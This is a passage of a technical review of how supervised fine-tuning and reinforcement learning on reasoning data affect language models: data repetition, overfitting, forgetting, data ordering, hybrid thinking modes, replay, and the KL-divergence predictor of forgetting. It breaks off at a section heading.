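| Test (%) | Base model | 20,000 traces, 1 epoch | 2,500 traces, 8 epochs |
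|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| GPQA | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 70.5 | 73.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 |
| Truthfulness (HaluEval) | 54.7 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Helpfulness on TruthfulQA | 94.4 | 86.3 | 96.2 |

Repetition gave better results than new examples on every benchmark except HaluEval. The IFEval result is the most relevant to capability loss. The single-epoch model lost 4.4 points on it, while the eight-epoch model lost only 0.8. The difference is small enough that chance could explain some of it, but there is no sign that repetition damaged instruction following. The single-epoch model may have been at an earlier point in the dip.

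Ren and colleagues' original run, with eight epochs on all 20,000 traces, did better still on most tests. They take this as evidence that variety helps. However, that run used 256 examples per update and so processed eight times as many examples in total, which could also explain its better results.

The advantage of repetition depends on the kind of trace. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) trained models on shortened reasoning and compared 64 epochs on 6,000 examples with one epoch on 384,000. New examples helped models trained on shortened traces more than those trained on fully written ones. In a format the paper calls implicit, models did worse after 64 epochs on the 6,000 examples than after one. The paper suggests that these models may have overfitted to problems of a particular length.

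Repetition may help for reasons largely unrelated to memorizing good examples. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, such as finding which few bits of a long string determine a yes-or-no label. Networks given fewer training examples learned in fewer steps, even when every update used the whole dataset, so that small and large sets were repeated equally often. Random labels on the small dataset sped up learning about as much as real ones.

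Liu and colleagues suggest that a small sample contains accidental patterns that make some layers grow faster than others, which speeds up learning in the rest. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much of the advantage. If pretrained language models behave similarly, the single-epoch runs may have done badly because they were undertrained, and better settings might close the gap. Nobody has yet shown this for a model the size of Olmo3-7B.

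### When close fitting does harm

Repetition eventually hurt the two Qwen models in Kopiczko and colleagues' study. Qwen3-4B fell from 29.1% at 8 epochs to 12.4% at 128, and Qwen3-8B fell from 37.6% at 16 epochs to 30.4% at 128. Most of the decline came after the models had memorized their traces and had little left to learn from further passes. The 128-epoch runs used only 400 traces, so lack of variety may be partly responsible. Model size alone doesn't explain the decline, because Olmo3-7B is slightly smaller than Qwen3-8B and held steady. Even at 128 epochs, both Qwen models did better than after one epoch on fresh data.

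Accuracy can also stay stable while a model gets worse in other ways. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* compared checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10 of a single Llama 3.1 8B finetuning run on 100,000 mathematics examples. Perplexity on the solutions to GSM8K problems was about 4.5 times as high at epoch 10 as at epoch 3.

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
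| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K with a neutral sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average of six out-of-distribution tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The later checkpoint was more than 90% confident in most of its answers. Its answers were also less varied, so taking several attempts at each problem helped it less.

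The out-of-distribution loss is small and uneven. Almost half of it comes from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so both checkpoints probably often failed to give a readable answer letter. The later checkpoint scored slightly higher than the earlier one on another of the six tests.

The epoch-10 checkpoint had also received more than three times as many updates as the epoch-3 checkpoint, so forgetting could have caused some of the losses. A second experiment in the study provides a better control. It multiplied the loss on each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token, so that text the model knew well counted for less. After the same ten epochs, perplexity on GSM8K was less than half that of ordinary training, and GSM8K accuracy was the same. The out-of-distribution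 average was 60.9%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. This suggests that memorization caused some harm, though more than half of the improvement again came from the MMLU questions.

Ren and colleagues tested when longer training becomes harmful. Training Qwen3-14B-Base for sixteen epochs with a gradually falling learning rate did no broad damage. With a constant rate, some skills outside mathematics declined late in training. When the researchers also doubled the rate, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, and answers grew longer again. In this model, broad damage to other skills came with damage to the new skill, as overfitting would predict. But a high constant rate also changes the weights more, so forgetting may have contributed.

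### Why loss is a poor guide to harm

Validation loss can rise without any harm when a model comes to favor one correct wording over others, and the slope of the loss shows why training has this effect. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a score z, and it turns these scores into probabilities p. The slope of the loss L for the score of token j is

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − 1 if j is the token in the training text, and p_j otherwise

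Each training update lowers the loss by raising the score of the token in the text and lowering the scores of all the others, including equally good ones. Suppose a model starts a step with "So" 70% of the time and with "Therefore" 30% of the time. If repeated training on "So" reduces "Therefore" to 1%, the loss on a held-out solution that uses "Therefore" rises at that position from −log 0.30 ≈ 1.2 to −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6, even if the model's mathematics is no worse.

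Developers still use validation loss, and it is somewhat informative. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to select all its runs, citing evidence that performance on real tasks largely follows loss. In the over-memorization study, a model trained with LoRA had its lowest validation perplexity at epoch 2 and its highest validation accuracy at epoch 9. The epoch 2 checkpoint scored 1.3 points lower on familiar mathematics but 2.7 points higher on out-of-distribution tests, so the rise in perplexity was a useful warning in this case. With a related training method, the lowest-perplexity and highest-accuracy checkpoints did almost equally well out of distribution.

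The number of passes a model can make over a dataset before validation loss rises also varies widely. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models could repeat the new data up to 64 times before overfitting. Those models had been pretrained for fewer than 1,000 steps, so they probably still had a lot to learn from each text.

Training loss can also be a misleading measure, especially in comparisons between datasets. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected correct traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems. They trained four base models on each set of traces. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, but the models trained on the gpt-oss traces did better.

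| Base model | Average on five mathematics tests, DeepSeek-R1 traces | Same average, gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The low loss on the DeepSeek traces does not show that the models overfitted them, because those traces contain more text that is easy to predict, such as routine arithmetic. Suppose that tokens where the reasoning takes a new turn have a loss of 1.6 and all others 0.05. The average loss is then about 0.2 if a tenth of the tokens are turning points and about 0.5 if three tenths are, even though the model predicts each kind of token equally well in both cases. In Li and colleagues' data, the average loss on important reasoning words after training was similar for the two sets of traces, at 1.5 for DeepSeek and 1.8 for gpt-oss.

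They attribute the worse results to the style of the DeepSeek traces, which often propose a new approach without following it through. In these traces, 33.3% of the steps propose an idea, compared with 22.5% in the gpt-oss traces, and the trained models learned to do the same. Training for longer and raising the limit on answer length did not eliminate the difference in results.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on parts of the DeepSeek data. Training on the half with the fewest words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively" raised the model's average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the half with the most lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so the benefit did not come from cutting long traces. The effect of filtering is modest next to Llama3.1-8B's 21-point gap, and other differences between the two sets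 of traces probably also matter. The results show that the source of the data can change how well a new skill generalizes, but the study tested only mathematics, so they do not show whether the source affects old skills.

### A cost that appears in the next stage

All of these experiments tested models as soon as training ended. Developers often train a reasoning model further, and repetition may make its reasoning easier to damage. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, so the training taught it no new mathematics. Three versions each received 140 updates of 32 solutions. The first trained repeatedly on a small set of solutions, and the second trained once on a large set. The third used the same few problems as the first but a new solution each time, which separates the effect of repeating text from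 the effect of having few problems.

Sheikh then trained each version on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The table gives accuracy on held-out competition problems when the model had to reason before answering. The last column gives results from a separate test with fewer instructions and three times the learning rate.

| Version | Problems | Times it saw each solution | After reasoning training | After one epoch of instructions | After the harsher test |
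|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 579 | 7.7 | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Large set, seen once | 4,480 | 1 | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| New solution at each visit | 579 | 1 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The three versions were almost identical until the later training, when only the version with repeated solutions lost accuracy. The version with new solutions had just as few problems but lost no accuracy, so repeating the text caused the loss. A brief return to reasoning training restored most of the lost accuracy, so this was spurious forgetting.

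LoRA, which Sheikh used throughout these runs, is part of the cause. It changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two small matrices, so the effect of changing one grows with the size of the other. Repetition had made these matrices larger, and later updates moved the model's weights 1.6 times as far as in the version that saw each solution once. When Sheikh merged the added weights into the model and started a new pair of matrices, the epoch of instructions did no harm. In the harsher test, however, the version with repeated solutions still lost 9.4 points more than the one without repetition.

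The extra loss from repetition ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across several runs of the harsher test, so its direction is much better established than its size. The base model could already solve 94.7% of the problems, so reasoning training had almost no room to improve it. Kopiczko and colleagues started from much weaker scores and updated all the weights, and nobody has checked whether their repeated-data models are equally fragile. This is worth checking because *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also found that a high score after SFT does not reliably predict the score after later RL.

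### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

RL can repeat a problem without repeating the solution, because the model writes new answers each time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, which the model could already almost solve. The following results are from this run and a similar run on another problem.

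| Training problems | 500 MATH problems | Six mathematics tests, average | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% | 48.0% |
| One, the better of the two | 73.6% | 35.7% | 55.8% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% | 42.2% |

Training on a single problem raised the mathematics score as much as training on 1,209 problems. It also raised the science score, while training on the larger set lowered that score by 5.8 points. More varied data thus coincided with a lower science score in this comparison, but training on a different set of 7,500 mathematics problems raised the science score to 51.6%.

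Before step 100, the models were already solving their one training problem almost every time, yet their test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. In the wind-pressure run, signs of overfitting appeared after about 1,400 steps, when the model had written more than a million answers to the problem. Its reasoning on that problem became a mix of correct working and unreadable text in several languages. Even this extreme overfitting did not spread to the test problems, where the model still wrote normally and scored well.

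Much of the gain in mathematics may come from better answer formatting. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the MATH score still rose by 27.4 points. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) later reported that RL on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves answers in physics, chemistry and biology. As with repeated traces, these gains may depend on the base model already having most of the skill.

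## Changing the mixture and order of instruction and reasoning data

Repeating examples tests for overfitting. To distinguish forgetting from a problem with the data mixture, researchers can train on the same instruction and reasoning data either one after the other or shuffled together. They can also leave one dataset out. If a capability is lost only when the reasoning data come second, the model has forgotten it. A loss that remains in the shuffled run suggests that the two datasets conflict. If a skill appears only when its data are included, the other runs never taught it.

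Researchers also need to test the model between training stages. If a skill is weak at the end, the model may have learned it and then lost it, or earlier training may have kept the model from learning it well. RL experiments from 2026 found both cases.

### Logic, science and mathematics

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from each of several subjects. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the final accuracy, in percent, on a subject when it was the only one trained on, the first of two, or the last of two.

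| Pair of subjects | Subject tested | Trained alone | Trained first | Trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Mathematics | 82.8 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| Mathematics and science | Science | 38.3 | 25.4 | 40.8 |
| Logic and science | Logic | 88.1 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Logic and science | Science | 38.3 | 37.5 | 38.1 |

The science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4% when mathematics training followed science training, which is forgetting. The logic score lost 5.1 points when science training came after logic training and 7.6 points when it came before. Forgetting can't explain the 7.6-point loss, because no training followed logic in that order. Training on science seems to have made logic harder to learn.

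When Yang and colleagues shuffled the logic and science problems together, the model did better on both subjects than when it trained on them one after the other, in either order. The two subjects are therefore compatible, and the losses came from training on them in separate stages. For mathematics and science, training on mathematics first worked best, and shuffling came second.

Runs with three subjects show the same problem with logic on a larger scale. Logic accuracy was 87.3% when training covered logic first, then mathematics, then science, but 63.8% in the reverse order. Forgetting would have the opposite effect, lowering logic accuracy more when logic came first. A shuffled run on all three subjects reached 95.4% on logic and 40.0% on science, though its 80.4% on mathematics was slightly below the 82.8% from training on mathematics alone.

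It is less clear that shuffling beats training on logic alone. The paper's main comparison gives 88.1% for logic alone, but its training logs show 97.7% on the logic test at the end of what appears to be the same kind of run.

Small effects of order also need repeat runs. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out 761 SFT runs on competition mathematics with 12 base models. The largest difference they found between two orders was 6.2 points. When they repeated the comparison twice, the difference was 1.0 points and then 1.5 points in the other direction. If RL runs vary as much, the 5-point loss in logic could be chance, but the 13-point loss in science and the 24-point gap in logic are harder to attribute to chance.

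Shuffling had a more dependable effect. It beat training in separate blocks for all six pairs of skills, by 4.8 points on average. Chen and colleagues traced 76% of that advantage to forgetting of the skill trained first, so testing only the most recent skill would miss most of the difference.

### Mathematics and open-ended chat

A program can check the answers to mathematics, science and logic problems. Chat is closer to what users expect of an instruct model, but RL on chat usually relies on another model to grade the responses. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on about 8,500 mathematics problems and 7,500 chat prompts. Training made two passes over each kind of data, whether the two kinds were used in sequence or shuffled together. Each score is an average over three benchmarks, and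 the chat average can fall below zero.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 | not given | not given |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Shuffled | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
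| Shuffled, with gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Llama is a fairly clear case of forgetting. Mathematics training after chat training eliminated its chat score, while shuffling the two datasets together preserved most of it. Qwen's chat score fell only 6.9 points when mathematics training came second. When mathematics came first, Qwen learned chat poorly and ended 9.6 points below the chat-only model.

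Cai and colleagues call this second effect rigidity. They found that mathematics training makes a model's word choices less varied, while chat training makes them more varied. When answers vary less, RL has fewer differences to compare. Llama didn't show this effect, since its chat score was slightly higher when mathematics training came first than with chat training alone.

Shuffling didn't help Qwen's chat score, which suggests that the two kinds of data conflict. Cai and colleagues looked for the conflict in the gradients, the directions in which each kind of data pushes the weights. The gradients for mathematics and chat often pointed partly against each other. "Gradient surgery" removes the opposing part. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, the mathematics gradient becomes

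g′_math = g_math − ((g_math · g_chat) / ‖g_chat‖²) · g_chat

and the chat gradient changes in the same way. For example, if g_math is (2, 1) and g_chat is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected mathematics gradient is (1.5, 1.5), which no longer pushes against chat. Cai and colleagues applied this separately to each component of the network. Qwen's chat score rose from 38.0 to 50.6 with no loss in mathematics.

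This is better evidence of interference than a low score in a shuffled run, because the loss disappears when the supposed cause is removed. But the loss came from only one of the three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, where the shuffled Qwen model scored 26.2 and the chat-only model scored 57.2. On the other two, the shuffled model scored about the same as the chat-only model (47.1 against 44.7, and 40.7 against 41.7). The shuffled runs also included a penalty for long answers, which may have affected AlpacaEval 2 more than the other benchmarks.

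The conflict between mathematics and chat also depended on the other data in the mixture. When Cai and colleagues added instruction-following data to the shuffled run, Qwen's chat score reached 49.3 without surgery, and surgery no longer improved it. So mathematics and chat are compatible in a model of this size.

Putting instruction-following data last gave mixed results. Qwen's instruction-following score was 39.2 when chat came first and mathematics second, but 26.2 when those two were reversed, compared with 33.2 in the shuffled run. A run on instruction data alone would help to show how much the other data lowered this score.

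After three-stage training on mathematics, then chat, then instruction following, Qwen scored 0.9 in mathematics, compared with 59.3 in the shuffled run. The model probably hasn't forgotten all its mathematics, because it averaged 35.3 on general knowledge and logic puzzles, higher than the shuffled model's 32.8. It may be giving answers in a format the scorer can't parse. In an earlier trial, Cai and colleagues found that mathematics scores fell sharply during chat training unless the mathematics reward had required the markers around the reasoning and the response to appear in a strict order.

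### A pipeline with four stages

Commercial developers often train in more than two stages. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on mathematics, then searching for answers, then e-commerce tasks with up to fifteen tools, and finally following instructions. All four stages used RL, and the search and e-commerce stages began with SFT to teach the format for calling tools. Each row gives scores at the end of a stage.

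| Stage completed | AIME 2026 | Search questions | Retail tasks | Instruction following (IFEval) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 | 79.0 |
| Search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 | 79.2 |
| E-commerce | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 67.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 79.5 |

The model learned competition mathematics and kept nearly all of that ability through the search stage. Its mathematics score then fell from 23.33 to 6.04 during e-commerce training, slightly below where it began, and its search score fell almost as far. Both scores were high immediately before the e-commerce stage, so the model forgot these skills rather than failing to learn them.

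Some of the lost ability was still in the model. The final stage trained only on instruction following, yet the MMLU score recovered completely and the search score regained 18.9 of its 30.6 lost points. The AIME score regained only 4.2 of 17.3. Overwritten knowledge would not return without training on it, so the recovery counts against Wang and colleagues' explanation that each stage partly overwrites the ones before it. E-commerce training may have led the model to treat ordinary questions like tool-using conversations, and instruction training could have corrected that.

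The researchers also took text written by the model after the mathematics stage and checked whether later checkpoints still ranked the same next token first. They did at almost every position where the mathematics model had been confident, and nearly all the changes were at the few positions where it had been unsure. Changes at a few key positions can still ruin a long solution, but this pattern would be unexpected if later training had erased the mathematics entirely.

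The instruction-following column shows how a skill that has not yet been taught can look like one that was lost. The mathematics checkpoint scored 43.3, which is 2.7 points below the base model's 46.0. If a developer compared it with the final model, which scored 84.8, it would seem to have lost more than 41 points, but the rest of that gap comes from instruction training it had not yet received.

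### Two correct ways to answer

Instruction data and reasoning data often give different kinds of answers to similar questions. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such disagreement by randomly splitting a set of math problems in half. The answers in the two halves followed conventions that were both correct but incompatible, much as one textbook might use 1/2 where another uses 0.5.

Training on the two halves of the data in sequence rather than shuffled together did not measurably change how well the models solved problems, but it did change which convention they used. The share of answers in one convention shifted by 27 percentage points on one set of problems and 44 on another, compared with half a point when both halves used the same convention. A model trained in sequence tends to adopt the later convention, while one trained on shuffled data ends up with a compromise.

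When the prompts named the convention to use, the effect disappeared. So a conflict between answer styles can look like a lost skill if the test accepts only one style, and naming the style in the prompt can remove the apparent loss. Chen and colleagues constructed all the conflicts that had this effect and tested only mathematics with short answers. The difference between answering with and without a long reasoning trace is much bigger than the differences in style they tested.

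### Training one model to think and not to think

Hybrid models apply this idea by using a thinking switch in the prompt as the label. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compares three models trained on 80,000 mathematics examples each. The first was trained only on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, the second only on direct solutions, and the third on a shuffled mixture with five traces for every four direct solutions. The table gives results on 500 MATH problems.

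| Training data | Accuracy, thinking | Tokens, thinking | Accuracy, no thinking | Tokens, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 86.7% | 4,341 | not tested | not tested |
| Direct solutions only | not tested | not tested | 53.1% | 430 |
| Mixture | 86.1% | 4,539 | 77.4% | 2,971 |

Training on the mixture barely hurt the model's performance with thinking on. With thinking off, its answers were nearly seven times as long as those of the model trained only on direct solutions, and they were full of words such as "wait" and "alternatively," which the direct model never used. Accuracy also rose by 24 points, so whether the result counts as a loss or a gain depends on what a developer wanted from the no-thinking mode.

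According to the paper's text, these models started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but a table caption lists the instruct version. The base version is more likely, because when the researchers trained the instruct version on 80,000 examples in the same proportions, its no-thinking answers averaged only 1,086 tokens and 63.2% accuracy, which doesn't match the table. If the models did start from the base version, forgetting how to be brief probably doesn't explain the long answers. The model trained on brief solutions throughout, but the traces in the mixture still changed how it answered.

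The mixture contained only about 44,000 traces, compared with 80,000 for the model trained on traces alone. This made no difference for Qwen, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.5% with thinking when trained only on traces and 72.2% when trained on the mixture. Conflict could explain that 13-point loss, but so could the smaller number of traces, since Llama's thinking accuracy kept rising in other runs as the researchers added data. Training a model on only 44,000 traces would distinguish between the two explanations.

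### The interference hypothesis

The paper suggests that the traces dominate training because they push the weights harder and more often than the direct solutions do. Lengths alone could produce this effect. If the training examples were about as long as the models' own answers, direct solutions would make up 44% of the examples but only about 7% of the tokens:

(4 × 430) / (5 × 4,341 + 4 × 430) ≈ 0.07

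If the loss is an average over tokens, short answers have little influence on training. The researchers could have tested this by giving each example equal weight regardless of length, or by measuring the gradients as Cai and colleagues did. They did neither, and describe the hypothesis as plausible but untested.

They got indirect evidence by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways, either on shuffled data throughout or on reasoning traces first and then on the mixture. They argue that a model that already knows how to reason only has to learn when to do so. The table gives accuracy and average response length on the MATH problems with thinking off. Before this training, the instruct model scored 75.0% with an average of 609 tokens.

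| Training examples | Shuffled throughout | Traces first, then the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.1%, 2,214 tokens | 47.3%, 871 tokens |
| 40,000 | 62.1%, 1,438 tokens | 43.5%, 799 tokens |
| 80,000 | 63.2%, 1,086 tokens | 51.9%, 640 tokens |
| 140,000 | 63.9%, 776 tokens | 63.6%, 586 tokens |

Training on reasoning traces first shortened the answers at every dataset size, but with fewer than 140,000 examples it also lowered accuracy with thinking off by 11 to 19 points. The paper emphasizes the better control over length and the unchanged accuracy with thinking on. The drop suggests that the model trained on shuffled data owed much of its accuracy to reasoning that had leaked into its direct answers.

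More data reduced the leak even in the shuffled runs, from 2,214 tokens to 776. A model seems to need many examples to learn what the switch means, since an unavoidable conflict would not shrink this way. Using twice as many direct solutions as traces also helped, shortening answers from 1,086 tokens to 761.

None of these runs matched the original instruct model's 75.0% with thinking off. Including direct solutions in the mixture did not preserve the skill, perhaps because the solutions were worse than what the model could already produce. Training on direct solutions alone gave only 53.1%, though that run started from a different model.

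### Qwen's hybrid models

Alibaba used the same order for Qwen3, training for reasoning first and then on both reasoning and instruction data in a stage called thinking mode fusion. The released models also produced some reasoning with thinking off. On the MATH problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 958 tokens in that mode and used words such as "wait" and "hmm," which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never used. Another language model classified 92% to 100% of the answers from three Qwen3 models as containing reasoning outside the thinking block. That figure probably overstates leakage, because any worked solution to a mathematics problem contains some reasoning.

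In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team stopped using hybrid thinking for its updated Qwen3 models and released separate instruct and thinking versions, saying that this would give the best quality. The decision suggests that the team thought combining the two modes reduced quality. It is weak evidence about what caused the reduction, since the updated models also had newer training and a company may split a product for other reasons. The team later restored hybrid thinking in Qwen3.5, so it evidently didn't regard the conflict as permanent.

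### Gains borrowed from thinking mode

If reasoning leaks into direct answers, a higher score with thinking off may not mean that the model has become better at answering directly. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) measured how much of such gains depends on the leak. They further trained three hybrid models with thinking off, using SFT, GRPO or a method in which the model learns from its own outputs, and tested them on 120 competition mathematics problems.

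For each original model, the activations in one layer were averaged while it wrote with thinking on, and again with thinking off. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction from no-thinking toward thinking. Further training usually moved the no-thinking activations along this direction, and they tended to move furthest in the models whose accuracy rose most.

To find out whether the movement caused the gains, Liu and Honavar changed the activations directly and left the weights alone. Pushing an untrained model toward thinking reproduced 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain of the best trained version. They then pushed the trained models back by exactly the distance training had moved them, and calculated

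leakage ratio = (trained accuracy − accuracy after pushing back) / (trained accuracy − original accuracy)

If training raises a model's score from 20% to 40% and pushing the model back lowers it to 30%, half the gain is lost and the ratio is 0.5. The nine checkpoints that had improved while moving toward thinking lost 42% to 79% of their gains.

The controls make it unlikely that the intervention lowered accuracy simply by disrupting the model. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. The same correction improved accuracy in two checkpoints that had become worse in training and had moved away from thinking. Pushing back made some answers repetitive, but 91% of the accuracy loss remained among answers that ended normally.

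Some of the remaining gain may also come from leaked reasoning rather than a new ability to answer directly, because a single direction may not capture all of the leakage. The study covers only competition mathematics, where reasoning helps most. Still, it gives developers a reason to check the length and content of direct answers before concluding that a hybrid model has kept its instruct skills.

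### Replaying general data during reasoning training

A developer can mix a small amount of general data into reasoning training instead of shuffling two full datasets together. *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, which first appeared in October 2025, tests this on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with RL on reasoning alone, its performance on a perception task fell 7% and was below the original model's after 100 steps. When the mixture included general data, including perception tasks, its performance ended about 2% above the original model's.

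The method, called RECAP, also adjusts how much each training objective counts. It gives each one a score s that is higher when its loss has recently been falling or fluctuating, and sets the weight of objective k among K objectives to

λ_k = K · exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Objectives that have stopped improving, such as using the right answer format, therefore count for less. With the default T = 5, the adjustment is small. Two objectives with scores of 1.5 and 1.0 would get weights of 1.05 and 0.95. Unless the scores differ by much more than this, most of the benefit probably comes from the general data rather than the changing weights.

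The fall during reasoning-only training shows that the model lost a skill it had, but the good final score with replay does not establish that replay prevented this loss. Replay also trains the model on perception, as the 2% gain over the original shows. The final score could therefore combine less forgetting with new learning, and the new learning could hide a loss that replay failed to prevent.

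A run on the general data alone would help to separate these effects. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model scores 60% on perception before training, 53% after reasoning training alone and 62% after reasoning training with replay. If training on the general data alone also gives 62%, reasoning training did no lasting damage when combined with replay. If it gives 70%, the reasoning data lower the score by 8 points even in the mixture, which suggests interference. The comparison is fair only if both runs include the same amount of general data.

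Researchers can also choose replay data from which the model has little left to learn. In Bethune and colleagues' runs, adding 1% of pretraining text nearly stopped forgetting. This result is more convincing because the models had already trained at length on similar text. For an instruct model, the equivalent would be its own correct answers from before the reasoning training. Researchers could also test old skills that the replayed examples don't cover, where an improvement is harder to attribute to practice on the test task.

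## Comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

A model's own correct answers make good replay data because training on them changes the model little. RL trains on the model's own answers throughout, and several studies in 2025 found that it causes less forgetting than SFT. Comparing the two methods also helps separate forgetting from overfitting, because researchers can vary how much the training answers differ from what the model would have written, independently of how closely the model fits them.

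### Comparing models that have learned the same amount

A method can appear to cause little forgetting only because it taught the model little. Suppose SFT raises the new-task score by 20 points and lowers the old-task score by 8, while RL raises the new-task score by 5 and lowers the old-task score by 1. If the developer had stopped SFT after a 5-point gain, the old-task score might also have fallen by only 1 point. A fair comparison therefore requires models that have reached the same score on the new task.

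Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL in *RL's Razor* by training dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate. They plotted each model's score on the new task against its average score on older skills, which included commonsense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. For each method, they then drew a curve through the best old-skill scores at each level of new-task performance. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward only for correct answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

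Each language experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one of three tasks. On all three, RL improved the new skill and left the old ones almost unchanged, while SFT weakened the old skills more at the same new-task score.

- **Mathematics:** Even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in old skills.
- **Chemistry questions:** SFT kept some of the old skills at first, but lost them rapidly as accuracy on the new task became high.
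- **Tool use:** The pattern was similar to chemistry, with most of the damage at high accuracy.

When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started with better general skills but still lost a substantial part of them in reaching high accuracy on the chemistry task.

The SFT answers came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The experiment therefore changed both the training method and the source of the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues then argued that the answers matter more than the method.

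### The KL law

They looked for a single measurement that would predict forgetting under either method, and settled on the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model on prompts from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the starting and trained models assign to answer y, and the result is averaged over prompts. This is the forward KL, which weights each answer by how often the starting model gives it, so it is large when training makes that model's usual answers rare. The penalty commonly used in RL is the reverse KL, which weights answers by how often the trained model gives them.

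RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues did most of this work on a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognize handwritten digits as even or odd and to sort pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the task had many equally good solutions, as most language tasks do.

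An invented example shows how much such solutions can differ. Suppose the starting model, given a picture of an even digit, assigns 16% to each of the five even labels and 4% to each odd one. One trained model gives 19% to each even label and 1% to each odd one. Another gives 91% to the label "0" and 1% to every other label. Both are right 95% of the time, but the first has a KL of 0.14 from the starting model and the second has a KL of 1.77.

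When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL for the classifier, runs from both methods fell on the same curve. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The fit was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71), which they attribute to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The table compares KL with other predictors in the classifier.

| Measure of change | R² |
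|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between output probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, best of two measures | 0.55 |

Weight change predicted forgetting poorly, which fits the survey of released models, where the few models whose weights had changed most forgot least. A developer can also measure this KL during training without deciding in advance which old skills to test.

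### Testing whether KL causes the difference

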